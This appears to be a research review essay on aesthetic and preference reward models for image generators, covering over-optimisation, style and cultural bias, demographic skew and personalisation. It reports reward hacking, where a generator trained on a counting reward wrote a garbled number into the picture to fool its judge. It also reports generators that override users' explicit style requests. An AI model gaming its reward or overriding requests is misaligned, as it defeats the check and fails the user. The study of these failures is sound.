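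*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that models with nearly the same LAION score can differ widely in other ways. In one experiment, the team trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise that score with a limited number of calls to the LAION predictor. An earlier method reached 7.80 and their new one 7.87. But on ImageReward, which takes the prompt into account, the earlier method's pictures averaged −1.69 and the new method's 1.14. The earlier method's pictures were also much more alike. Both methods penalized distance from the base model, so that penalty alone didn't prevent the earlier method's low ImageReward score and lack of variety.

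A strange style that appears after heavy reward training may come from a flaw in the taste predictor and not match the taste of any of its raters. The predictor learns from a limited set of pictures, so its scores for very different pictures are guesses, and training can steer the generator towards pictures that are scored much too high. Something similar happened in one of Black and colleagues' experiments, where the reward depended on showing the right number of animals. The generator learned to write something like the number into the picture, which reflected nobody's preferences. It put "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles, and the vision-language model scored the picture as if it showed six.

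The obvious way to tell the two apart is to show people the new pictures. Arena's voters preferred Ban and colleagues' retrained FLUX.2 [dev] to the base model, so people wanted at least part of that change. The gain was much smaller for Ideogram 4, which was a better generator to begin with. Its rating rose from 1204 to 1224, which means the retrained version would be expected to win about 53 in 100 comparisons with the original. The new rating has a margin of error of 13 points.

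Researchers have several ways to limit the damage. Black and colleagues looked through the versions saved during training and picked the last one before the pictures deteriorated. Clark and colleagues found that turning down the added weights worked better than stopping early or adding a KL penalty. Ban and colleagues let automatic checks cancel the reward:

$$\bar z = z - v \cdot \max(z, 0)$$

Here $z$ is the picture's preference score relative to others in the same batch, and $v$ is 1 if a check finds a known fault, such as garbled text that nobody requested, and 0 otherwise. A faulty picture gets no reward for its looks. Passing the checks adds no bonus, so the generator isn't rewarded for learning to satisfy them.

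One of these checks detects excessive photorealism by comparing the new picture with the base model's picture for the same prompt. It applies only when photorealism conflicts with the prompt, such as a request for a cartoon. The check may well block voters' real taste as well as errors. If Arena's voters like photorealistic pictures in general, the preference model has learned their taste correctly and the drift toward photorealism is inherited from them, though it still fails the user who wanted a cartoon.

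Su and colleagues found a similar failure with HPSv3. Given a prompt for a flat vector logo on a white background, the generator trained on HPSv3 produced a photorealistic portrait on a black one. Clark and colleagues' larger model sometimes made detailed pictures when prompted for a simple drawing.

### Which scores developers still use

Much of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion, which is old by 2026 standards. Recent papers and technical reports show that taste predictors are still in use, though some identify the predictors more clearly than others.

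| Source | Documented use | Taste predictor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kang and colleagues, December 2025 | Reward for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL | LAION predictor, HPSv2 |
| *CRAFT*, March 2026 | Filter for generated training images | Human Preference Score 2.1, PickScore, an aesthetic score |
| *HiDream-O1-Image*, May 2026 | Filter for training images | "An aesthetic scoring model" |
| *SeFi-Image*, June 2026 | Filter for training images | Aesthetic scores under the team's own rubric |
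| Ban and colleagues, October 2026 | Reward for FLUX.2 [dev] and Ideogram 4 | Arena's preference model, PickScore |
| Kim and colleagues, November 2026 | Reward for noise correction in SDXL-Turbo | LAION predictor, PickScore, ImageReward |

Researchers use the LAION predictor as a reward mainly when studying training methods, with older open generators. It is free and fast, and its gradient is easy to calculate, so it is convenient for testing a new algorithm. Such papers keep the predictor in use, but they are not evidence that the makers of a current commercial generator rewarded it for a high LAION score. The predictor's easy availability is not evidence of that either. The documentation for NVIDIA's *Aesthetic Filter*, for example, doesn't list the generators whose developers have used the filter.

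The case for PickScore is stronger, because Ban and colleagues used it to train a current generator in 2026, three years after volunteers from social media made the choices it was trained on. They also found that a preference model trained on more votes brought further gains. Companies with their own users therefore have a reason to replace the public scores with models trained on those users' votes. Their generators would then learn the taste of people outsiders know even less about.

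Some developers may be moving away from learned taste scores. *Lens* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with "optimized reward rubrics", which are written criteria for judging a picture. If the developers publish a rubric, anyone can read that part of the standard. But if it includes a criterion such as "pleasing composition", a model still has to score how pleasing the composition is, using a standard it learned in training.

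Outsiders can only infer how raters' taste shaped most closed commercial generators. Su and colleagues call reward models a core component of modern text-to-image systems, and the largest companies probably use them, though not necessarily the public ones. If a company's pictures resemble those that score highly on the LAION predictor or PickScore, the company may have trained on that score. Alternatively, its own annotators may have similar taste, or polished pictures of that kind may already have been common on the web.

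## Which styles the scores favour, and whether one standard of taste can serve everyone

A taste predictor can score any picture, including old paintings. Outsiders can therefore run it on art whose maker, period and style are on record and see which kinds it scores highly, without needing a company's training data. Taylor and colleagues did this with the LAION predictor, scoring 249,351 public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and 81,444 from WikiArt, a user-edited online art encyclopedia.

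### Scores for museum art

Only 177 of the museum's images scored 6.5 or higher, and all of them are by western or Japanese artists. They include 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. Two Japanese printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of them. Lowering the threshold to 6 raises the total to 3,284 images, but 97% of these come from five of the museum's 19 departments.

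| Department | Images | Median score | Images scoring 6 or more | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 21% |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 8.2% |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 4.1% |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 435 | 0.7% |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0.1% |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 0.03% |
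| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0.02% |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0% |

WikiArt covers mainly western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s, so differences in score within it reflect style more than culture. The predictor gave 6.5 or more to 208 of the 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès and 168 of the 170 by Antoine Blanchard, both French painters of city scenes, but to only one of Picasso's 762 and none of Salvador Dalí's 479. Cortès and Blanchard supplied 0.5% of the WikiArt images but about 16% of those that scored 6.5 or more. No abstract painting scored as high as 6.

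### Culture, medium or subject

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor scores art by white western taste. A rival explanation is that it gives high scores to flat, realistic pictures from anywhere and low scores to photographs of objects such as vases and masks. Taylor and colleagues accept that this may partly explain the scores.

The department figures fit the rival explanation better. European sculpture and decorative art has a median of 4.72, almost the same as the 4.71 for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art scores lowest of all. The zero in the last row of the table is weak evidence of cultural bias. If those 6,191 images had scored 6 or higher at the same rate as European sculpture, about two would have done so, and chance would produce none about one time in seven.

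Japanese prints score highly, which is a problem for the cultural explanation. Taylor and colleagues attribute the scores to a long western fascination with "eastern" art. This may be right, but the theory then fits a high score for non-western art as easily as a low one, which makes it hard to test. A simpler explanation is that Hokusai and Hiroshige made many landscapes, and landscapes also score highly in WikiArt.

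Flatness can't be the whole explanation either. WikiArt's cityscapes have a median of 5.97, about a point higher than its abstract paintings, although both are flat. The predictor doesn't simply reward likeness to a photograph, since impressionist paintings have a slightly higher median (5.89) than realist ones (5.87), and the museum's European paintings outscore its photographs. Dalí painted often impossible scenes with great precision, and his median of 5.17 is below Picasso's 5.51. Most high-scoring images show a believable view of a place or a person. Taylor and colleagues looked at 27 randomly chosen images with scores of 6.5 or more, and all of them showed nature, a city or people.

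A better test of cultural bias would compare pictures of the same kind, such as painted portraits from Persia, India and France. The museum's departments are too mixed for this. Islamic Art, for example, includes ceramics and carpets as well as manuscript paintings. The remedy depends on why images score low. Developers could use a separate cut-off for objects if the cause is how museums photograph them, but they need different raters if Persian portraits score lower than French ones. Whatever the cause, a filter set at 6 removes every image from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania.

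### Asking for an unattractive picture

Low scores for unusual art would matter less if users could still get it by asking. Guo and colleagues tested this by requesting deliberately unattractive pictures. They had a language model rewrite 300 captions of everyday photographs, adding to each two to four qualities that people usually dislike, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a frightening mood. Ten generators each made one picture from every original caption and one from every rewritten version.

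A vision-language model then picked which of the two pictures better fitted the rewritten prompt. Its choices agreed well with people's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

DanceFlux, a version of the generator FLUX.1 [dev] retrained for high scores on HPSv2.1 and for fit to the prompt, did badly. About 64% of the time, its picture from the rewritten prompt fitted that prompt no better than its picture from the original caption.

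The next table gives average HPSv3 scores for both pictures, both judged against the original caption. A generator that follows its prompts should score high in the first column of numbers and much lower in the second.

| Generator | Preference training | Original caption | Rewritten prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | Probably some | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux | HPSv2.1, with CLIP for fit to the prompt | 13.9 | 12.8 |
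| FLUX.1 Krea | One team's own taste | 12.1 | 7.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Starting version | 11.7 | 6.5 |
| The same, retrained | PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| Nano Banana (Google) | Undisclosed | 12.1 | 2.7 |

DanceFlux's supposedly unattractive pictures scored higher than FLUX.1 [dev]'s ordinary ones. Retraining on PickScore also made the unattractive pictures more attractive, but it didn't significantly lower the share of prompts on which the generator succeeded. This may be because Guo and colleagues counted even a slightly better fit as a success.

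They then gave taste predictors both pictures along with the rewritten prompt. HPSv3 gave the higher score to the picture that fitted the prompt less well 62% of the time, HPSv2.1 44%, ImageReward 24% and PickScore 15%. CLIP and a similar model called BLIP, neither of them trained on preferences, made this mistake only 9% and 4% of the time. Since several of the taste predictors build on CLIP or BLIP, preference training seems to have made them worse at judging whether a picture fits its prompt. Guo and colleagues write that reward models do very poorly on this task. That is fair for HPSv2.1 and HPSv3, but PickScore did about as well as GPT-5-Chat, a general model from OpenAI.

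The comparison of emotions was cleaner because the researchers generated pictures of happy people and edited them to change only the emotion, as far as possible. When the prompt described anger, HPSv3 scored the angry version higher than the happy one only 19% of the time. It scored the version matching the prompt higher 32% of the time for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so 79% to 96% of the time across the three emotions.

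Photographers also use blur and grain on purpose. Guo and colleagues found 2,928 photographs with such effects among the contest entries in AVA and had a generator make a clean picture of the same content for each. HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, even though the prompt asked for the effect. This is a large gap, since HPSv3's scores usually run from about 0 to 15.

A comparison with famous art is less convincing than the photographs, where both pictures in each pair shared a prompt. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86 on HPSv3, which would have put them tenth of twelve on its August 2025 ranking of image generators, and Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23. But the paintings and the generators' pictures had different prompts, and preference scores are most meaningful for comparing images with the same prompt.

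### The dispute over a universal standard

Guo and colleagues use these results to argue against training generators strictly toward one general standard of beauty. Their main argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People's tastes differ.
2. A single score encodes an average of those tastes.
3. Training on that score makes generators override explicit requests for pictures that the average person would dislike.
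4. Users therefore lose control over their own pictures.

An average of people's tastes can mean different things. The blog post *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes Krea, a company that makes image-generation tools. Krea's team argues that if one user loves fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, merging their judgments produces a model that satisfies neither.

Whether this happens depends on how quickly people's liking falls as a picture moves away from their ideal. Suppose Ben's ideal colour saturation is 2 out of 10, Carla's is 8, and each one's displeasure grows with the square of the distance from the ideal. For a picture with saturation $x$, their average liking is

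$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(x-2)^2+(x-8)^2\right] = -(x-5)^2-9$$

Average liking is highest at 5, which neither Ben nor Carla wants. But if each likes only pictures within one point of their own ideal and is indifferent to the rest, average liking has two equal peaks, around 2 and around 8, and a generator trained on it could make both kinds of picture. If a third person shares Carla's taste, her peak becomes higher, and heavy training would leave Ben with almost nothing he likes. A single score can therefore lead to a compromise nobody wants or to pictures that suit only the majority.

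The third premise has the most direct evidence, but critics could blame weak prompt-following instead of taste. Guo and colleagues reply that the less heavily trained generators handled the same prompts better, and that CLIP and BLIP could usually tell which picture fitted the prompt. This is a good reply for DanceFlux, but Nano Banana is a harder case. Its ordinary pictures scored about as high as FLUX.1 [dev]'s, yet it followed the unusual requests far better than any other generator in the test. Guo and colleagues cite this as proof that following such requests needn't make ordinary pictures worse. It also suggests that a polished default style doesn't have to override explicit requests.

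Rewarding a generator for following prompts in general may not be enough to make it follow requests for a particular style. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on GenEval, which tests skills such as counting objects and placing them correctly, did only slightly better than the original. A generator can put three cups on the left of a table and still fail to make them ugly when asked, so developers probably need to reward fit to the requested style as well.

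People most often defend an average as a sensible default. A user who types "a dog" hasn't specified a style, so the model has to choose one, and most people would rather have an attractive dog. Guo and colleagues accept this but object to applying the default when the user has asked for something else. Popularity is a poor reason to override a request, since giving one person the ugly picture they asked for takes nothing from anyone else.

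Another defence is that blur and bad lighting are usually mistakes, so developers should train generators to avoid them. Guo and colleagues concede that low clarity might count as a flaw, but they don't accept that a dark mood or an unrealistic style does, and the contest photographs show that even blur can be intentional. Guo and colleagues also warn of "reversed alignment", in which people adapt their taste to what the generator tends to make. This is plausible, but they studied generators and predictors and did not test whether users' taste changes.

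### How much taste people share

How good a default can be depends on how much people's tastes overlap. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) measured this overlap with 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna. Each woman rated 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces, then rated them all again a week later so that the researchers could separate stable preferences from random variation. About half the women rated by their own taste, and the others guessed what people in general would like.

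For the first group, the researchers compared two amounts of variation in the ratings. Shared taste, $V_{\text{shared}}$, is variation between pictures that all the women agreed on. Private taste, $V_{\text{private}}$, is variation that depended on which woman was looking at which picture. The private share of taste is

$$\frac{V_{\text{private}}}{V_{\text{private}}+V_{\text{shared}}}$$

Private taste's share was 74% for abstract art and 36% for faces. The figures rise to 79% and 44% if private taste includes a general tendency to give high or low ratings.

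These shares limit how well any single score can predict each person's taste. Even a perfect measure of shared taste would correlate at only about 0.5 with a typical woman's stable preferences in abstract art (the square root of the 26% that is shared), compared with 0.8 for faces. The limit would probably differ for other people and pictures, but a better predictor could not remove it as long as each picture gets the same score for everyone.

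People also seem to know less about each other's taste in abstract art. The average ratings from the women who guessed what others would like correlated at 0.98 with the first group's ratings for faces, but only 0.64 for artworks. Developers may be similarly unreliable at judging which abstract pictures the public likes. The twin study *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* notes that people tend to agree about faces and natural landscapes, but much less about abstract images.

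The size of the disagreement still leaves out its direction. Two people may both prefer figurative paintings, one strongly and one weakly, or they may want opposite things. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, reanalysed ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters to tell these cases apart. In simplified form, the analysis treats a person's rating of a picture $x$ as

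$$\text{rating}(x) \approx w_1 f_1(x) + w_2 f_2(x) + \dots$$

Here each $f$ measures a feature of the picture, such as how figurative it is, and each $w$ is how much the person values that feature. If everyone's $w$ for a feature has the same sign, a single score at least changes that feature in the direction everyone prefers. Anyone whose $w$ has the opposite sign gets pictures that are worse for them on that feature.

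For faces, Higashi found no statistical evidence that people weighted features in opposite directions. For artworks, the 553 raters in LAPIS differed most in how they valued figurative over abstract pictures, and 28% leaned the opposite way from the average. The weights had a single peak, with no separate group of dissenters, and their average was only 0.62 standard deviations from zero. In a normal distribution, that would put 27% of people on the opposite side. A predictor trained on these raters would therefore favour figurative art because of a fairly mild average preference, and training a generator strongly on the predictor's scores could almost eliminate abstract pictures.

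On one set of photographs, 29% of raters had the opposite taste to the average, preferring still lifes and close-ups to the landscapes and architecture that most people liked. The LAION predictor also gives high scores to landscapes and city scenes, so using it to select or reward pictures could favour images that such viewers like less.

The share of people whose overall taste runs against the average differs between groups of raters. It was 9.6% among the original LAPIS raters, but only 3.1% among 129 university students in Japan and China who rated 2,345 of the LAPIS artworks. Higashi can't say whether culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale caused the difference.

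Balancing a rater pool by age and sex may not capture this range of taste. Higashi could predict well how much a LAPIS rater liked abstract art from a profile of their judgments, but the profile contained little information about age, sex or interest in art. A pool could therefore have the right mix of ages and sexes and still include too few people who love abstract painting.

### Generators with a declared taste

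Developers can also stop trying to please everyone. In 2025, Krea and Black Forest Labs, the company behind the FLUX generators, released FLUX.1 Krea, which Krea's team trained toward its own taste. The team wanted to avoid the "AI look" of waxy skin, bright light and blurred backgrounds. According to the account quoted in *the rise of opinionated models*, the team found that the LAION predictor favoured bright images, blurry backgrounds and overly soft textures, and concluded that it was useful for removing bad pictures but not for choosing the best ones.

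In Guo and colleagues' tests, FLUX.1 Krea followed requests for unattractive pictures better than the other FLUX.1 versions. But Krea started from a raw version of the generator, without the preference training that FLUX.1 [dev] had probably received, so the result isn't clear evidence for a declared taste. The release announcement, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, reports that people liked Krea's pictures about as much as those of the company's commercial FLUX1.1 [pro]. If so, a small team's taste can have wide appeal, which is hard to reconcile with the view that tastes differ too much to combine.

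Krea's next generator partly returned to using a general score. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues still object to aesthetic filters because a filter may treat deliberate blur as a defect, and they use aesthetic scores only to remove extremely poor images. But the main reward in their reinforcement learning is a "general aesthetic model" trained on people's choices between pictures, alongside rewards for following the prompt, rendering text and avoiding deformities. For an earlier training stage, the team collected the judgments in house from people who knew the generator's quirks.

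When generators have declared tastes, users have control mainly through their choice of generator. This works only if there are enough good generators with different tastes and users can tell what those tastes are. *The rise of opinionated models* predicts more such generators as training gets cheaper, including private ones for animation studios. Someone with unusual taste who doesn't work for such a studio may still find no generator that suits them.

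### Predicting one person's taste

The alternative is to learn each user's taste. Krea's *K2 Studio* builds a "taste profile" from the images a user likes, their comments and any rules they add, and Midjourney's personalisation feature also learns from users' choices. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images made with FLUX.2 and Nano Banana, with 15 people rating each image. They trained a predictor called PAMELA on these ratings and on ratings of photographs and artworks.

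PAMELA uses the image, the prompt, facts about the user such as age and gender, and a list of numbers that represents the user's taste. A new user must first rate about 15 images. PAMELA then finds the five people in its training data whose ratings suggest the most similar taste and combines their numbers into a list for the new user, giving closer matches more weight.

The team tested it on 27 new users. The table shows how often each predictor identified the higher-rated of two images, first for individual users and then for the average of their ratings.

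| Predictor | Individual users | Average rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LAION predictor | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| ImageReward | 59.8% | 57.6% |
| HPSv3 | 64.3% | 67.7% |
| PAMELA | 66.3% | 68.0% |

The LAION predictor was barely better than chance on these recent pictures. PAMELA beat HPSv3 by only two percentage points for individuals, and some of that lead may come from its training on the same kind of images and ratings as the test.

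Pairs on which users disagreed are a better test of personalisation, because a predictor that gives everyone the same score can be right only half the time. On these pairs, PAMELA was right 61.4% of the time for users in its training data and 55.2% for new ones. It therefore captures some individual taste, but not much of a new user's. Near-ties account for some of the errors. On the full set of pairs, accuracy rose to nearly 80% when the team left out pairs that a user had rated almost equally.

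Averages can also make a predictor look better than it is for any individual. Chen and colleagues, who compared raters by education, age and other traits, proved that for any predicted score $\hat{s}$ of an image and the ratings $s_1,\dots,s_n$ that people gave it,

$$\left|\hat{s}-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\right| \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\hat{s}-s_i\right|$$

A predictor's error on the average rating is never larger than its average error on individual ratings. If one person gives a picture a 2 and another gives it an 8, a prediction of 5 matches the average exactly but is 3 points off for each person. Predictions for individuals can improve without making predictions of the average worse. When Chen and colleagues trained a predictor on many small, random groups of raters instead of the full group, its predictions for new individuals improved by 20.9% and its predictions of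 averages stayed about the same.

Maerten and colleagues also used PAMELA to steer a generator. A language model wrote 20 variations of a prompt, FLUX.2 [dev] made a picture from each, and the best-scoring prompt became the starting point for the next round, for up to five rounds. People then compared the pictures without knowing how each was made. Pictures optimised for the viewer's own taste had an Elo score of 1065, those optimised for another user 1038, and the original pictures 1016. At those scores, people would prefer a picture made for them to the original about 57% of the time, and to one made for somebody else about 54% of the time. So nearly half the gain over the original didn't depend on whose taste the team used. The study covered only 18 prompts and six users, all of whom had contributed to PAMELA's training data.

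Pictures optimised for HPSv3 scored 959, well below the originals. The researchers describe them as oversaturated and suggest that general scores overfit to the taste of the largest groups of raters. Steering pictures toward the average taste of younger users also made colours more saturated. This fits their suggestion, since most of HPSv3's reported annotators were between 18 and 40. But the evidence comes from a few example pictures, and over-optimisation could produce garish colours whatever the raters liked.

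A personal score can also override what the user asked for. One prompt described raw concrete walls with fig trees, but in two separate runs for the same user, the optimised prompt moved the scene to a mystical forest. Maerten and colleagues take this as a sign that PAMELA captures the user's taste consistently, but a user who wanted bare concrete would have got a forest both times. Another prompt asked for floating rocks inspired by surrealist art, and PAMELA steered the pictures toward photorealism.

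Personalisation could also narrow what each user sees. A profile based only on pictures a generator has already shown can't reveal that a user who keeps choosing forests would also love an abstract painting. Taste in one area may be a poor guide to taste in another. In Higashi's data, whether someone opposed the majority's preferences in art didn't predict whether they did so in fashion or landscapes. Maerten and colleagues didn't follow users over time, so their results don't show whether people tire of pictures made to suit them.

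Developers can reward variety directly. Krea trained a language model to expand short prompts into detailed ones and found that it tended to settle on one safe, high-scoring style. Lee and colleagues added a reward for producing different-looking pictures from the same prompt. When they reduced that reward during training, variety quickly fell again, so they kept it throughout.

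## Which people the scores favour

A generator that makes pictures in many styles can still fill them with the same kind of person. Demographic skew in depicted people means that some groups appear more or less often than in a chosen reference, such as the public, the unfiltered training images, or the same generator's output without the score. The last two references matter most here because they help separate the score's effect from what the generator learned from web images, which alone may have taught it to make nearly every doctor a White man. Researchers have used three tests to look for the score's effect.

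| Test | What it compares | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering | The people in images above a cut-off with those in the whole collection | Groups may appear in different kinds of picture |
| Identity swap | Scores for versions of an image that differ only in the person's identity | Other details usually change too |
| Optimisation | The people in generated pictures before and after a search or training for higher scores | The result also depends on the generator |

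A predictor may give a photograph the same score when the woman in it is swapped for a man, yet a filter that uses those scores can still keep more portraits of women. This would happen if portraits of women more often came from professional photographers and the predictor scored professional work higher.

### Captions above the cut-off

Taylor and colleagues ran the filtering test on captions. They took the 1.2 billion web images that the LAION predictor had scored 4.5 or higher and searched the captions of those scoring 6.5 or higher for words that refer to groups of people. To see whether a word was more common there than expected, they calculated its pointwise mutual information (PMI):

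$$\mathrm{PMI} = \log\frac{P(\text{word and score}\ge 6.5)}{P(\text{word})\;P(\text{score}\ge 6.5)}$$

If a word appears in 1% of all captions and 2% of those above the cut-off, the fraction is 2 and the PMI is positive. A PMI of zero means the word is as common above the cut-off as in the whole collection. A negative PMI means the filter removes a larger share of the images with that word than of images overall.

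"Woman" and "women" had the highest PMI of all the terms. They also appeared in the most captions above the cut-off (15,706). Images whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely to pass. Mentions of Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were more common than expected, while mentions of Jews and Muslims were less common. Asian and African terms did better than Latino, Caucasian and European ones.

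PMI doesn't measure how many captions contain a term, and that number can be tiny. The terms for "white" and "Latino" both had a PMI of −0.95, so they appeared roughly 40% to 50% as often as expected, depending on the base of the logarithm. But 9,617 captions above the cut-off contained "white", and only 26 contained a term for Latinos. "Gay" appeared in 102, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in 9, "bisexual" in 2 and "non-binary" in none.

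Captions are weak evidence about who is in the pictures, and the LAION predictor doesn't use them. Caption writers mention only what seems worth mentioning. Taylor and colleagues point out that captions often leave out that someone is White, so the low figure for "Caucasian" doesn't show that pictures of White people score badly. Many words are also ambiguous. "White" can describe snow, "African" can describe an elephant, and "Christian" can be a first name.

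Even when a caption is correct, it doesn't show whether the score reflects the person or the kind of picture. "Woman" is a common word in the titles of painted portraits, which tend to score highly, while captions may refer to men more often by name or job. The cut-off of 6.5 is far stricter than the 5 that Stable Diffusion's developers used, so the same imbalances may have been smaller in their training images.

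### Changing only the person

The identity swap avoids captions altogether. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used three collections of generated images in which a person's race or gender changes while the rest of the picture stays nearly the same. They scored these images with prompts such as "a photo of a nurse" and, for each predictor and prompt, fitted

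$$s \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race} + \beta_2\,\text{gender} + \beta_3\,(\text{race}\times\text{gender})$$

Here $s$ is the score and $\beta_2$ is the difference in score between women and men. If the predictor responded only to image quality and the images were equally good, every $\beta$ except $\beta_0$ would be close to zero.

The largest gender gaps were for occupations, and they generally followed American employment statistics. Women scored higher for jobs that mostly women do, and men for jobs that mostly men do. However, men also scored higher for a substantial number of majority-female jobs, while women did not score higher for majority-male ones. The gaps were smaller in a collection where uniforms and backgrounds gave more information about the job.

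These gaps may come from stereotypes about jobs and have little to do with taste. A model that learned from web captions which pictures go with the word "nurse" will probably score a picture of a woman as a better match than one of a man. That stereotype could enter a preference model through CLIP before any rater has made a choice.

The racial gaps look more like a preference. HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person". If the scores had only linked White faces with good qualities, images of White people should have ranked low for that prompt, as they did with VQAScore, a measure of how well an image fits its text.

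Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that the swaps are imperfect. Earrings, facial hair and small parts of the background sometimes change along with the person, and a predictor may respond to those changes.

### Who appears after optimisation

For the optimisation test, the same team used ReNO on three one-step generators to search for starting noise that produced high-scoring images, without changing the generators' weights.

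In one experiment, the prompts specified a gender and often a race and an everyday activity, such as riding a bike or eating a pizza. A classifier rated each picture's NSFW ("not safe for work") content as neutral, low, medium or high, and the team counted everything above neutral. With PickScore as the reward, the search raised the share of such pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

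*Bias at the End of the Score* warns in its supplement that such classifiers may flag some groups' bodies more readily than others'. It therefore also measures how much of each visible person was bare skin, excluding the face. With PickScore, this share rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men, so the classifier alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

In another experiment, the prompts named a job but no race or gender. The generators rarely produced varied people for such prompts, so the team searched for starting noise that produced, for example, a Black female doctor from "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". They then raised the score and checked who was in the picture. To classify race, they used CLIP to compare the picture with photos of people who had stated their own race, and chose the group it most resembled.

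The next table shows results for 1,800 pictures, 62% of which the classifier initially put in the White group. The last column combines the figures for all groups.

| Score raised | Black people classified as White afterwards | White people classified as another race afterwards | Share of all pictures classified as White |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HPSv2 | 86.1% | 0.9% | 95% |
| ImageReward | 80.5% | 3.3% | 90% |
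| CLIP | 32.8% | 13.4% | 67% |
| Fine detail only | 10.4% | 9.7% | 61% |
| PickScore | 8.0% | 21.6% | 54% |
| LAION predictor | 5.7% | 36.4% | 44% |

The "fine detail" score is a control that didn't learn from any images. It left the overall mix almost unchanged, so the generators' tendency to draw White professionals can't by itself explain the results for HPSv2 and ImageReward. Using CLIP to classify the pictures could distort the figures for scores built on CLIP. But ImageReward is built on BLIP, a different model, and its effect was nearly as large as HPSv2's.

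Abdel Magid and colleagues conclude that reward models collapse demographic diversity. This fits the results for HPSv2 and ImageReward, but PickScore and the LAION predictor moved more people out of the White group than into it. A developer who switched from HPSv2 to PickScore to avoid the racial shift would be using the score that increased sexualised pictures the most.

The starting mix depended on which noise searches succeeded, so the last column doesn't predict what users would see. The researchers also tested only one-step generators and didn't retrain any of them. Their results show which way each score pushes a picture, but reward training could have a larger or smaller effect on a generator's output.

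### Skin lightness in real photographs

Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion by changing only the lightness of the skin within each image. Xu used software to lighten or darken the skin in steps in 54 generated faces and 210 photographs of real ones, then scored every version with four predictors.

On the generated faces, the LAION predictor gave higher scores to darker versions. Choosing the highest-scoring of four versions made the skin about one level darker on a six-level scale that dermatologists use. This shift disappeared with the real photographs. The unaltered photograph tended to score highest, and making the skin lighter or darker lowered the score by similar amounts. Applying the same change to everything except the skin lowered the score about as much, which suggests the predictor was reacting to the alteration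 and not to skin colour.

Only the LAION predictor's preference disappeared in the real photographs. PickScore still slightly favoured darker skin, and HPSv2 switched from favouring darker skin to favouring lighter skin.

This doesn't refute Abdel Magid and colleagues, and Xu doesn't claim that it does. A lightened photograph of a Black man still shows a Black man, with the same hair and features, whereas the identity swaps changed those too. Abdel Magid and colleagues had considered classifying people by skin tone but rejected this method because it depended too much on the lighting in generated pictures and ignored features such as hair. The two studies agree where they overlap most closely, since neither found that the LAION predictor pushes generated faces towards lighter skin or a White appearance.

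Xu's result casts some doubt on identity swaps that use only generated people, such as those by Abdel Magid and colleagues. If a predictor reacts differently to generated and real faces, the racial rankings from those swaps may not hold for photographs. This matters more for developers who filter web images, since they mostly score real photographs. Reward training and noise searches score generated pictures, so results for generated faces are directly relevant there.

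Xu attributes the difference to how the generator renders different skin tones. That explanation is incomplete, because each comparison used versions of the same picture, with the same rendering. Generated faces may be too brightly lit on average, in which case darkening them would often improve the picture.

### Attractive faces

The evidence that the scores favour attractive people is clearer, and some of it comes from the raters themselves. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. The participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were photographs of celebrities. Some had to rank the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, everyone rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

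The researchers then compared the two real photographs in each set. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, even when they were told to judge fidelity. Both photographs were real, so differences in realism don't explain this. But participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, and some may have adjusted their ratings to match their rankings.

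Mannering and colleagues used these rankings to simulate a public leaderboard. They matched the less attractive real faces (average attractiveness 34) against the more attractive generated faces (average 68). The generated faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only about 12 points.

The attractiveness gap was about 34 points in the first simulation and 10 in the second, so the much smaller lead in the second doesn't necessarily mean that people preferred generated faces for some other reason. The researchers describe the 124 points as a sign of vulnerability, not an estimate of how distorted real leaderboards are. Visitors to a real leaderboard compare all kinds of pictures, many of them without faces.

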